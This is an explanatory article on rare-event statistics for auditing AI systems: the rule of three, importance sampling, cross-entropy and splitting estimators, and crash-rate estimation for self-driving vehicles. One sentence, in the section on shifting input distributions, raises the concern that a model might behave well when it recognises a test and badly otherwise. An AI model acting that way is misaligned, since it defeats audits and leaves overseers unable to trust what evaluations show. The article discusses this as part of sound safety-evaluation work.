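# Rare-event estimation and adversarial search in audits of AI systems

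## What an audit by sampling can show

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure by simple counting. Engineers use it to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail in an earthquake, or an aircraft in turbulence. Adversarial search instead looks for an input that makes a system fail, whether or not that input would come up in normal use. Both matter for auditing AI systems because the simplest audit, which runs the system on a batch of cases and counts the mistakes, provides little information about failures rarer than about one per batch.

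Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI that checks the state of the plant and approves or refuses each valve setting an operator proposes. An inspector could pull ten thousand past approvals and check whether any led to dangerous pressure. This is a sampling audit, which judges a system by running it on a set of cases, or collecting cases it has already handled, and checking the results. The inspector could instead examine the plant model that predicts how pressure responds to each valve, along with the rules that turn a prediction into an approval. This is a structural audit, which judges a system by examining the explicit model, rules, code or proof that produces or authorizes its decisions.

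If the plant model is right and the rules refuse every setting that would push the pressure too high, the structural audit covers even settings that no operator has ever proposed. The sampling audit covers only settings like those in the record, and only up to some rate of error. But the record shows how the real plant behaved with its corroded pipes, and the plant model may leave out the corrosion.

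Real assessments often mix the two. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes how experts judged the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. They tested the software intensively and analysed its code (about 100,000 lines) with MALPAS, a tool that examines a program without running it. MALPAS could not analyse some of the more complex code, and the tests did not mirror the demands the reactor would really make, so nobody could derive a failure rate directly from the results. The original requirement was at most one failure in ten thousand demands, but the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in a thousand.

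### The failure probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the quantity at stake a formal definition:

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

M is the system under audit. D is the input distribution, the stated probability of each possible input x. C is the failure detector. It can be a rule, a program or an AI judge, and it checks the outcome and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from D leads to an outcome that C flags.

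What an audit can show depends heavily on C and D. For some systems C is easy to write down. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. C is harder to write down for a language model. One workable method, from the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, is to give code the model has written to a second model, ask whether it contains bugs, and count every "yes" as a failure. This makes C precise, but the audit then measures what the second model flags, and that model may miss bugs.

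Littlewood points out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that a harm rate depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as the model, so changing either one changes the rate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors who sample areas of a company assume that those areas are representative, and they cannot detect problems in systems they did not sample.

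Chance can enter this definition through the input and through the answer. The input is uncertain because nobody knows which valve request comes next. For ordinary software, this is more or less the only source of chance, because a program that fails on an input will generally fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Language models, however, usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. Wu and Hilton remove this second source by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. This makes M a fixed function of its input.

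In normal use, a model's answers to the same prompt can differ enough to change the verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers with sets of 20 answers to the same prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that a single answer agreed with the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. A model can also fail at a temperature of zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) recorded a failure rate of about 5.5% at that setting on a small Gemma model from Google.

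The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that the model, sampling its answer at random, responds with a given behaviour. Averaging it over D gives the failure probability, which doesn't show how failures are spread across inputs. For example, a system that always fails on one input in a million has the same failure probability as a system that fails on every input one time in a million. An attacker who finds such an input can make the first system fail at will, whereas making the second fail takes about a million attempts with any prompt.

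### What a clean record rules out

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is naive sampling. The auditor draws n cases from D, runs the system on each, and reports the fraction that fail. Often that fraction is zero, and the auditor then has to decide what this shows about the failure probability.

If an audit samples n independent cases, each with failure probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the largest value that would still give a clean record a 5% chance. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05 gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so after n clean cases the bound is about 3/n. Drug regulators use the same bound, called the "rule of three", which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain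 side effect, its rate could still be as high as one in 500.

A sample with no harmful responses is good evidence against common failures. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. But to rule out a rate above one in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million cases with no harmful response.

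The figure of 3 million cases understates the work, because the system must get through all of them without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million, ten times safer than required, would still fail at least once in a run of that length about a quarter of the time. A failure can force the auditor to start again. If engineers fix the fault, Littlewood argues, the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free cases since the fix, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. A developer who retrains a language model after a bad answer seems to be in much the same position.

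Safety engineers encountered this limit decades ago. The number of failure-free demands needed to support a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by it for 99%. At 99% confidence, Littlewood therefore asks for about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a rate of one in a thousand and 46,000 to support one in ten thousand. Testing on that scale is feasible for reactor protection software, and engineers ran a test of this kind on the Sizewell system. It is infeasible for airliners, where a commonly quoted target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to show that an observer who starts out ignorant and then watches a system run for t hours without failure can give it only even odds of surviving another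 t hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also concluded that statistical methods require too much testing to be useful for life-critical software.

If a harm is rare enough, a clean record can neither rule out a given rate nor provide decent evidence of improvement. Kaur gives the example of a developer who says that a new model has halved the rate of a harm from one in 1,000 prompts to one in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the old rate as under the new one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the old rate only from 50% to 44%.

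The bound also depends on what counts as a case. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several milestones. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent has failed ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, an auditor can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the risk of the agent completing the task is at most 1% over a campaign of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

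Published results often leave unclear what was sampled and how many times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of challenges, each with 30 attempts, and Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the 3/n bound, and a result of "0%" with no denominator supports no bound.

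### What it costs to measure a rate

Ruling out a rate is cheaper than measuring one. Suppose the auditor wants the failure probability itself, to within 10%. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the standard derivation. Each case contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so the fraction of failures in n cases has variance p(1 − p)/n. The typical error is the square root of that. Dividing by p gives the relative error e, the error as a share of the true value:

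e = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Estimating a small failure probability p with relative error e requires n ≈ 1/(p e²) samples, enough for the auditor to expect 1/e² failures. For 10% error, that is 100 failures. If one case in a million fails, the auditor needs 100 million cases. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² samples.

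| Failure probability | Clean cases needed to rule out a higher rate (95%) | Cases needed to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Beck and Zuev note one strength of naive sampling, which is that its accuracy does not depend on how many variables describe an input or on the shape of the region where failures lie. The formula holds even if failures are scattered throughout the space of inputs. An auditor needs to know only how to draw from D and how to apply C, and nothing about the inside of the system.

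### Why one in a million matters

A system that handles a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* mentions billions of queries a day for large language models, which at the same rate would mean thousands of daily failures. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A thousand clumsy answers are a nuisance, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that might, given some rare project description, propose something that causes harm on a large scale. If even one such proposal is unacceptable, the tolerable failure rate is well below one over the total number of uses. Confirming a rate that low by sampling would take a test set larger than the deployment, which is unlikely to be available.

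The input distribution can also change. Suppose the valve AI approves dangerous settings whenever two particular sensors fail together, which happened in one request per million in the old logs. A hard winter that freezes both sensors could raise that to one in a hundred, making the same AI ten thousand times more likely to fail. The 3 million clean cases were sound evidence about the old D but provide very little evidence about the new one. An attacker may also cause a shift by choosing inputs deliberately. The Alignment Research Center worries too about a model that behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't, in which case the move from testing to deployment is itself the shift.

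### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures occur

Given these sample sizes, an auditor can try to do better in two ways, which are easy to confuse but which Corso and colleagues distinguish in their survey. In falsification, the auditor looks for any input that makes the system violate its requirements or, in one variant, the most likely such input. In failure probability estimation, the auditor estimates how often violations occur under D.

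Finding a failure is easier than estimating how often failures occur, and for many purposes it is enough. A single dangerous approval refutes the claim that the valve AI never makes one, and it gives engineers something to fix. But an input found by deliberate search does not show how often failures occur, because the search did not draw it from D. Operators might type that input every day or never. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because there may be no failures to find or the search may have been too poor to find them.

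To compare a system with a tolerable level of risk, an auditor needs to measure its probability of failure. Importance sampling does this by drawing cases from a distribution where failures are common and then reweighting them. Splitting does it by expressing a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. Red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a model to make it misbehave, is mostly used to find failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests combining the two aims by treating the red team as an input distribution and estimating how likely its process is to produce a failing input, even if it has never yet done so. This probability is well defined, but it applies to the red team's input distribution, not the users'.

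None of these methods examines the rules behind a decision. Where such rules exist, a structural audit can use them to reach a conclusion about every input at once. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Corso and colleagues also judged in 2020 that large neural networks were generally too big for formal verification, often leaving testing from the outside as the only feasible option. This explains the appeal of proposals such as the guaranteed-safe AI framework, which would build AI systems with something explicit to check. For systems not built that way, the question is how close better sampling can come to what a structural audit offers. This depends on how far below one in a million it can estimate probabilities with a practical number of runs, and how much it can establish about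 inputs to which D gives almost no weight.

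## How rare-event estimators work

Importance sampling and splitting need fewer runs than naive sampling because they spend more of them on failures, or close to them.

### Importance sampling

The valve AI's two sensors fail together in one request per million. Suppose the AI approves dangerous settings only during some of these double faults. An auditor with a simulator can make both sensors fail in half of the test cases, which makes the double fault 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use. Each dangerous approval should therefore count as 1/500,000 of a failure. If 15% of all test cases end in a dangerous approval, the failure probability is 0.15/500,000, or 3 in 10 million.

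The general version takes one line of algebra. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution that the auditor uses instead, and F the failure probability. Let 1(fail) be 1 for an input that fails and 0 for any other. Then

F = E_p[1(fail)] = Σ p(x) · 1(fail) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1(fail) = E_q[(p/q) · 1(fail)].

E_p and E_q are averages over inputs drawn from p and q. The middle step multiplies and divides by q(x), so it holds as long as q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under p. The auditor draws n inputs from q, runs the system on each, adds up the importance weights p(x)/q(x) of the inputs that fail, and divides by n. The expected value of this estimate is exactly F for any valid q. But the auditor must be able to calculate p(x), which naive sampling does not require. This is a problem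 when the auditor has only a log of user requests, because the log provides samples from p but no formula for p(x).

The choice of q determines how much the answer varies from one repetition to the next. The ideal proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x) · 1(fail) / F.

Every draw from q* fails and has the same weight, F, so a single run would give the exact answer. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) point out in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* that nobody can use q* directly, because its formula contains the unknown F. An auditor would also need to know already which inputs fail. In practice, the aim is to find a q that resembles q* and is easy to draw from.

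*A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple method for a normal (bell-curve) distribution, which is to find the most likely failing input and move the centre of the distribution there. This works well if the failure region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failing inputs never leaves the region.

Suppose a failure is any value above 5 drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true failure probability F is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and naive sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with 10% relative error. The most likely failure is at 5, so importance sampling can draw from q, a normal distribution centred on 5 with the same standard deviation. About half of these draws fail, and a draw at z has weight e^(12.5 − 5z), which is about 4 in a million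 at z = 5 and smaller beyond it. The average squared weight, counting non-failures as zero, is 6.7F². The squared relative error after n draws is therefore (6.7 − 1)/n, so about 570 draws give 10% relative error.

### When the proposal misses a region

Now suppose that any value below −4 is also a failure. This second kind of failure has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times that of the first, and raises the total failure probability to 3.20 × 10⁻⁵. An auditor who knows only about the failures above 5 and keeps the proposal centred there will draw a value below −4 about once in 10¹⁹ attempts. The 570 draws will almost certainly look the same as before, and the auditor will report 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, give or take 10%. That estimate is about 110 times too low and roughly 1,100 standard errors from the true value.

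This is under-coverage, which means that the proposal gives almost no probability to a region that holds much of the true failure probability. The error bar can't reveal the problem, because the auditor calculates it from the spread of the weights in the sample, and the sample doesn't include the missing weights. The identity still holds, and the estimator is still right on average, but only because a draw very rarely lands below −4 with a weight above 10¹⁴ and pushes the estimated "probability" into the hundreds of billions. Measuring the total to within 10% with this proposal would take about 6 × 10²¹ draws. Naive sampling would need about 3 million, and even 100,000 naive draws would probably turn up a few failures and show that something was wrong with the lower figure.

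Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They put the failure regions above γ and below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and centre the proposal on γ. As γ grows, the estimate approaches the probability of the upper region alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample stays small while the true relative error grows exponentially.

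An auditor who knows about both regions can fix this easily by taking half the draws from a normal centred on 5 and half from one centred on −4. About 1,000 draws then measure the total to within 10%. With a real AI system, though, the auditor usually doesn't have a list of the ways it can fail.

### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that estimating a rare event's probability takes roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target q* and the proposal q. This divergence is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over inputs drawn from q*. With far fewer draws the estimate is usually much too low, and with far more it is usually close, provided that the logarithm doesn't vary too much around its average.

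Naive sampling is a useful check on the rule. There q is p, the ratio q*/q equals 1/F for every failure, and the exponential of the divergence is 1/F, which is the number of draws it takes to expect one failure. For the example above, the rule gives these figures:

| Failures | Proposal | Divergence | Exponential of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | Standard normal (naive sampling) | 15.1 | 3.5 million |
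| Above 5 | Normal centred on 5 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Above 5 or below −4 | Standard normal (naive sampling) | 10.4 | 31,000 |
| Above 5 or below −4 | Normal centred on 5 | 43.6 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Above 5 or below −4 | Half centred on 5, half on −4 | 2.1 | 8 |

The last column gives only the rough number of draws at which estimates start to become reliable, and 10% accuracy takes at least a hundred times as many. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rule with an exact condition. The estimate converges on the true value if and only if, for a failure drawn from q*, the ratio q*/q divided by the number of draws shrinks to zero. In the example with the missed region, a typical failure lies below −4, where the ratio is around 10¹⁹, so a reliable estimate needs at least that many draws.

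The exponential makes inputs with many parts difficult. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the proposal tosses N fair coins and the target tosses N coins that each land heads with some higher probability. If that probability is 70%, each coin adds 0.082 to the divergence. For 100 coins the exponential is about 3,700, and for 1,000 coins it is about 5 × 10³⁵. Each coin's mismatch is small, but the mismatches multiply. The result is weight collapse, where one or two draws carry nearly all the weight.

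A common check for weight collapse is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of mismatch. By that relation, n draws are worth about n divided by one plus the divergence. In the example with a single failure region, one plus the divergence is 6.7, so 570 draws are worth about 85 draws from the ideal proposal. That is consistent with the 100 or so failures that 350 million naive draws would produce.

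The effective sample size detects weight collapse only among regions the draws have reached. If the second failure region is added and the auditor's draws miss it, the auditor would still calculate an effective sample size of 85. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated variance has a similar flaw. They used up to a million draws in the 100-coin case to estimate a quantity known to equal 1, and the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, wrongly suggesting convergence. They recommend checking the largest weight as a share of the total, which did better on the same problem but can also fail. In their counterexample, the proposal picks evenly among a huge number of points, one of which holds half of the target's probability. Until a draw hits that point, all the weights are equal, so the check does not detect the problem.

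### Learning a proposal

An auditor who can't work out where the failures are can try to learn a proposal from the runs themselves. The standard way is the cross-entropy method, for which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, wrote a widely used introduction. The auditor picks a family of distributions, such as normals with an adjustable centre, and looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q*. This amounts to fitting the family to a sample of failures. At the start there are no failures to fit, so the method works up to them through easier targets. It needs a score that measures how close each run came to failing, such as the peak pressure after a valve moves. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes the loop:

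1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, run the system and sort the runs by score.
2. Set a temporary failure level that only the top fraction of runs reach, say the top 10%.
3. Refit the proposal to those top runs, using importance weights to correct for the proposal that produced them.
4. Repeat until the temporary level reaches the real one, then draw a fresh batch and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

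For failures above 5, with the width of the normal held fixed, the first batch comes from the standard normal, and its top 10% lie above a level of 1.28. The weighted average of those draws, about 1.76, becomes the new centre. The second round raises the level to about 3.04 and the centre to 3.32, and the third raises them to about 4.60 and 4.80. In the fourth round more than 10% of the draws exceed 5, so the level is set to 5 and the centre settles at about 5.19. With 1,000 draws per round, the search takes 4,000 draws to find a good proposal for an event that naive sampling would produce once in 3.5 million draws. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the same method to estimate crash rates in simulated traffic.

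If the method fits the width as well, the estimator's variance can become infinite. In the example, failures cluster just above 5, so the normal closest to q* has a standard deviation of only 0.18. It rarely draws from far out in the tail, and the weights there grow so fast that the variance is infinite. Beh and colleagues prove this for a family of problems that includes the example. They also show that the proposal still needs vastly fewer draws than naive sampling before its estimates approach the true value. But they conjecture that once both methods have enough draws to work, naive sampling may converge faster.

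A more serious weakness is that the fitted family may be unable to cover every failure region. Arief and colleagues tested a two-dimensional problem with two main failure areas and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal found only one of the areas, and its estimates were about half the true value even though the reported relative errors were mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normals did well, but the auditor has to know that two are needed. In a second problem, failures lay in every direction outside a five-dimensional ball. Even mixtures of 25 to 75 normals gave estimates that looked precise but were too low, although adding components narrowed the gap.

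Gao and Karniadakis try to make such misses less likely. They start with about 20 components, and the algorithm removes unnecessary ones. They also mix in a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces more draws far from the centre, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. On their test problems, their method was more accurate and more stable than the version of cross-entropy they started from.

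Mixing a broad distribution into the proposal limits the damage, but the auditor still needs enough draws to reach the missed region. Suppose the auditor in the two-region example takes 10% of the draws from the original standard normal. No weight can then exceed 10, which rules out absurd estimates. But only about 57 of the 570 draws come from the standard normal, and the chance that any of them lands below −4 is about one in 550. The auditor would still nearly always report the low figure with a small error bar.

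High dimensions also make the proposal hard to learn. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) notes that fitting the centre and spread of a normal distribution in high dimensions takes a great many samples, even when they can be drawn from a good proposal. As a rough calculation, suppose an input has d independent coordinates and the auditor estimates the centre by averaging m failures. Random error in the average adds about d/(2m) to the divergence. With 100 failures and 1,000 coordinates, that is 5, which multiplies the required sample by about 150. With 10,000 coordinates, it is 50, and the multiplier is about 5 × 10²¹.

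### Splitting

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that when the target and the proposal are too far apart, one can either draw more samples or bring them closer by passing through intermediate distributions. Splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, takes the second course and does without importance weights altogether. It uses a score, as the cross-entropy method does, and a ladder of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where a score of L_K or more is a failure. An input can reach a level only if it has also reached every lower one, so

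F = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_{K−1}).

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ becomes a product of nine probabilities of 1/10, and each of those is easy to estimate by counting. The work goes as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the original distribution, run them, and set the first level so that a tenth of them reach it.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
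3. Spread the copies out. Make a small random change to each one and run the system again. Reject the change if the score drops below the current level. If the new input is less likely than the old one under the original distribution, accept it only with probability equal to the ratio of the two. Repeat this many times for each copy.
4. Set the next level so that a tenth of the new inputs reach it, and go back to step 2. Stop when the level reaches real failure, and multiply the fractions together.

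Step 3 is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general way to sample from a distribution by taking small steps. After enough steps, the N inputs behave like fresh draws from the part of the original distribution above the current level.

If the draws at each level were independent, each estimated fraction of 1/10 would have a squared relative error of 9/N, by the formula for naive sampling. Over nine levels, these squared errors add up to about 81/N. An overall relative error of 10% therefore needs N = 8,100, or about 73,000 draws across all levels, where naive sampling needs 100 billion. Taking 1,000 small steps per input at each level after the first raises the total to about 65 million runs, which is still about 1/1,500 of the number naive sampling needs.

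The saving depends on the score. If the valve AI fails when pressure builds up, selecting inputs with higher peak pressure moves the search toward the failures. If it also fails because of a software fault that strikes at ordinary pressures, the inputs close to that fault have unremarkable scores, and the first few levels discard them. Small steps are then unlikely to reach that region again. Splitting can therefore suffer a form of under-coverage too, even though it has no proposal distribution. In the two-dimensional problem that Arief and colleagues tested, splitting's estimates were 30% to 40% too low. They note that splitting has good theoretical properties when it can sample perfectly at each level, but they knew of no efficiency guarantee that also accounts for the imperfect sampling in step 3.

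*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) was an early application to neural networks. Webb and colleagues estimated what fraction of a given region of inputs made the network fail, while most researchers at the time tried to prove formally whether the region contained any failing input. For an image classifier, the region was a small box around one picture, containing every version in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The score was the margin by which a wrong label beat the right one, so a score of zero or more meant a misclassification.

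The first test used a network small enough for formal verification, with six inputs, trained to predict whether two cars would collide. Of the 500 properties to check, 172 had counterexamples. Splitting with 10,000 inputs per level found a counterexample for all 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. Naive sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for naive sampling.

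Webb and colleagues then tested splitting on image classifiers, the largest of which had about 2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Splitting agreed with naive sampling wherever failures were common enough for naive sampling to measure. For rarer failures, they could check only that the estimates varied little between runs and converged as the number of steps increased. The agreement is good evidence that the method works on these networks, but the estimates for rarer failures could be consistent even if every run missed the same region of failures.

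Two features of the setup limit its use in an audit. First, splitting would run forever on a network with no failures, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. That zero is a statistical judgement and lacks the certainty of a counterexample, which proves a failure. Second, the input distribution consisted of random alterations to a single picture, so an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ is the share of altered copies that fool the classifier, not the error rate on the pictures people submit. Webb and colleagues add that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective attacker, who needs only one counterexample, however rare they are.

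### A certified upper bound

Arief and colleagues looked for a method that would not underestimate the failure probability without warning. Their method draws a boundary around a region certain to contain every failure and measures the probability of that region. The result may be higher than the true failure probability, but overlooking a group of failures can no longer make it too low.

The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Suppose each coordinate of an input measures how severe some condition is, with zero as the mildest. The assumption is that if an input fails, any input at least as severe in every coordinate also fails. It follows that if an input is safe, every input that is no more severe in any coordinate is also safe. One safe run at a pressure of 6 and a temperature of 4 therefore shows that every combination of pressure from 0 to 6 and temperature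 from 0 to 4 is safe.

In the first stage, the auditor collects runs with any method that produces many failures and near-failures, such as the cross-entropy method. Each safe run marks a rectangle as safe. Anything outside the combined rectangles might fail, and if the assumption holds, all real failures lie there.

In the second stage, the auditor estimates the probability of that outer region by importance sampling. This is now much easier because the region has an explicit description. The auditor can search it for all its dominating points, which are the most likely failing inputs in each part of the region, and build a mixture with one component centred on each. Because the mixture includes every dominating point, the kind of under-coverage seen in the two-region example cannot occur.

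The combined rectangles have a jagged edge with many corners, and each corner can add a component. Arief and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to separate safe runs from failures, and shift its threshold until everything it classes as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. The resulting boundary is smoother and still encloses every failure. In a car-following simulation, this boundary reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. A poor classifier makes the bound looser, but the bound remains valid.

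The method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that its estimate is no more than a chosen percentage below the true failure probability. The number of runs needed grows only with a power of log(1/F), so going from a failure probability of one in a million to one in a trillion multiplies the work by a modest factor. The method's upper bounds were valid in the experiments, including for failures outside the five-dimensional ball, where the cross-entropy estimate was too low. On a random-walk problem, the bounds were at most 2.5 times the true value.

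The method depends on the shape assumption, and it is easy to think of systems that break it. Suppose the valve AI handles moderate pressures badly, but an emergency cut-off makes very high pressures safe. After a safe run at very high pressure, the method would treat as safe a rectangle that contains the dangerous moderate range, and the "upper bound" could be far too low. For language model prompts, it is unclear what the coordinates would be, or what would make one prompt more severe than another in all of them. Arief and colleagues suggest that a system without the right shape might be translated into coordinates that have it, but leave this to future work. The method also needs an input distribution with a known formula and light tails.

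An auditor who knows how a system works may be able to show, by examining its rules as a structural audit does, that more severe conditions never make it safer. Sampling can support this assumption but can't prove it, because there could be an exception among the untested conditions. For the car-following simulation, Arief and colleagues plotted crashes on two-dimensional slices through 5 of the 15 input dimensions, and every slice was consistent with the assumption.

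## Estimating the crash rate of self-driving vehicles in simulation

With these estimators, it is much harder to estimate how often a self-driving vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic than when following a single car, because crashes are rare and any nearby driver can do something unexpected at any moment.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles on real roads without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 10% would require observing about 100 deaths, which would take about 9 billion miles at the human rate.

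In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its vehicles had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo puts the first reduction at 841 crashes, which implies that its vehicles had roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,030. That many crashes is enough to measure the vehicles' injury crash rate to within about 7%, and the difference is strong evidence that they are safer than human drivers on those roads. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because even 270 million miles without a death would only just match Kalra and Paddock's requirement.

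Road data also has limits that more miles won't remove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the vehicles travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The software also changes, and Waymo is moving to a sixth-generation system. Littlewood's argument about repaired programs implies that miles driven by an old version are not full evidence about a new one. Waymo describes its road data as retrospective validation. Such data comes too late for a developer deciding whether to let a new system onto the road, who needs an estimate from simulation instead.

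### Traffic learned from highway video

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated the crash rate on a simulated stretch of highway, partly because they thought it infeasible to prove formally that a vehicle drives correctly. Their input distribution is a model of how people drive, learned from video of traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. One neural network drives a simulated car while a second tries to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving, and training continues until the second network has difficulty telling them apart. The team trained several driving networks this way and fitted a normal distribution to the weights in their final layers. Each simulated run draws new weights from that distribution, so the surrounding cars drive a little differently every time.

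Each run places the vehicle under test among five others on about 2 km of road. The input is 404 network weights plus each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed, roughly 500 dimensions in total. The score is the shortest time-to-collision in the run, where time-to-collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A run counts as dangerous if its score falls below a threshold. The team measured time-to-collision from the centre of the vehicle under test, so a hit on the side gives a lower value than a hit on the front or back, and the runs below the strictest thresholds include many sideswipes.

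The team used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal, but kept it close to the original distribution. The proposal could shift the average of each network weight by at most 0.01 and could not change the spread. The limits on starting positions, angles and speeds were looser. All these limits reduce the risk of the importance weights collapsing, which is severe in 500 dimensions, and they keep the simulated drivers reasonably human. They also stop the proposal from moving far towards the failures, which probably explains why the gain was modest. The learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling, by boxing in the vehicle under test and making the cars behind it about 20% faster.

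The team was able to do 1.3 million naive runs as a baseline for a vehicle that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
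| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the two strictest thresholds, importance sampling gives smaller errors than the same number of naive runs and agrees with the baseline. At 0.19 seconds its estimate is about 2.5 standard errors too low. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal (100 rounds of 5,000). If the team had used all 600,000 runs for naive sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling.

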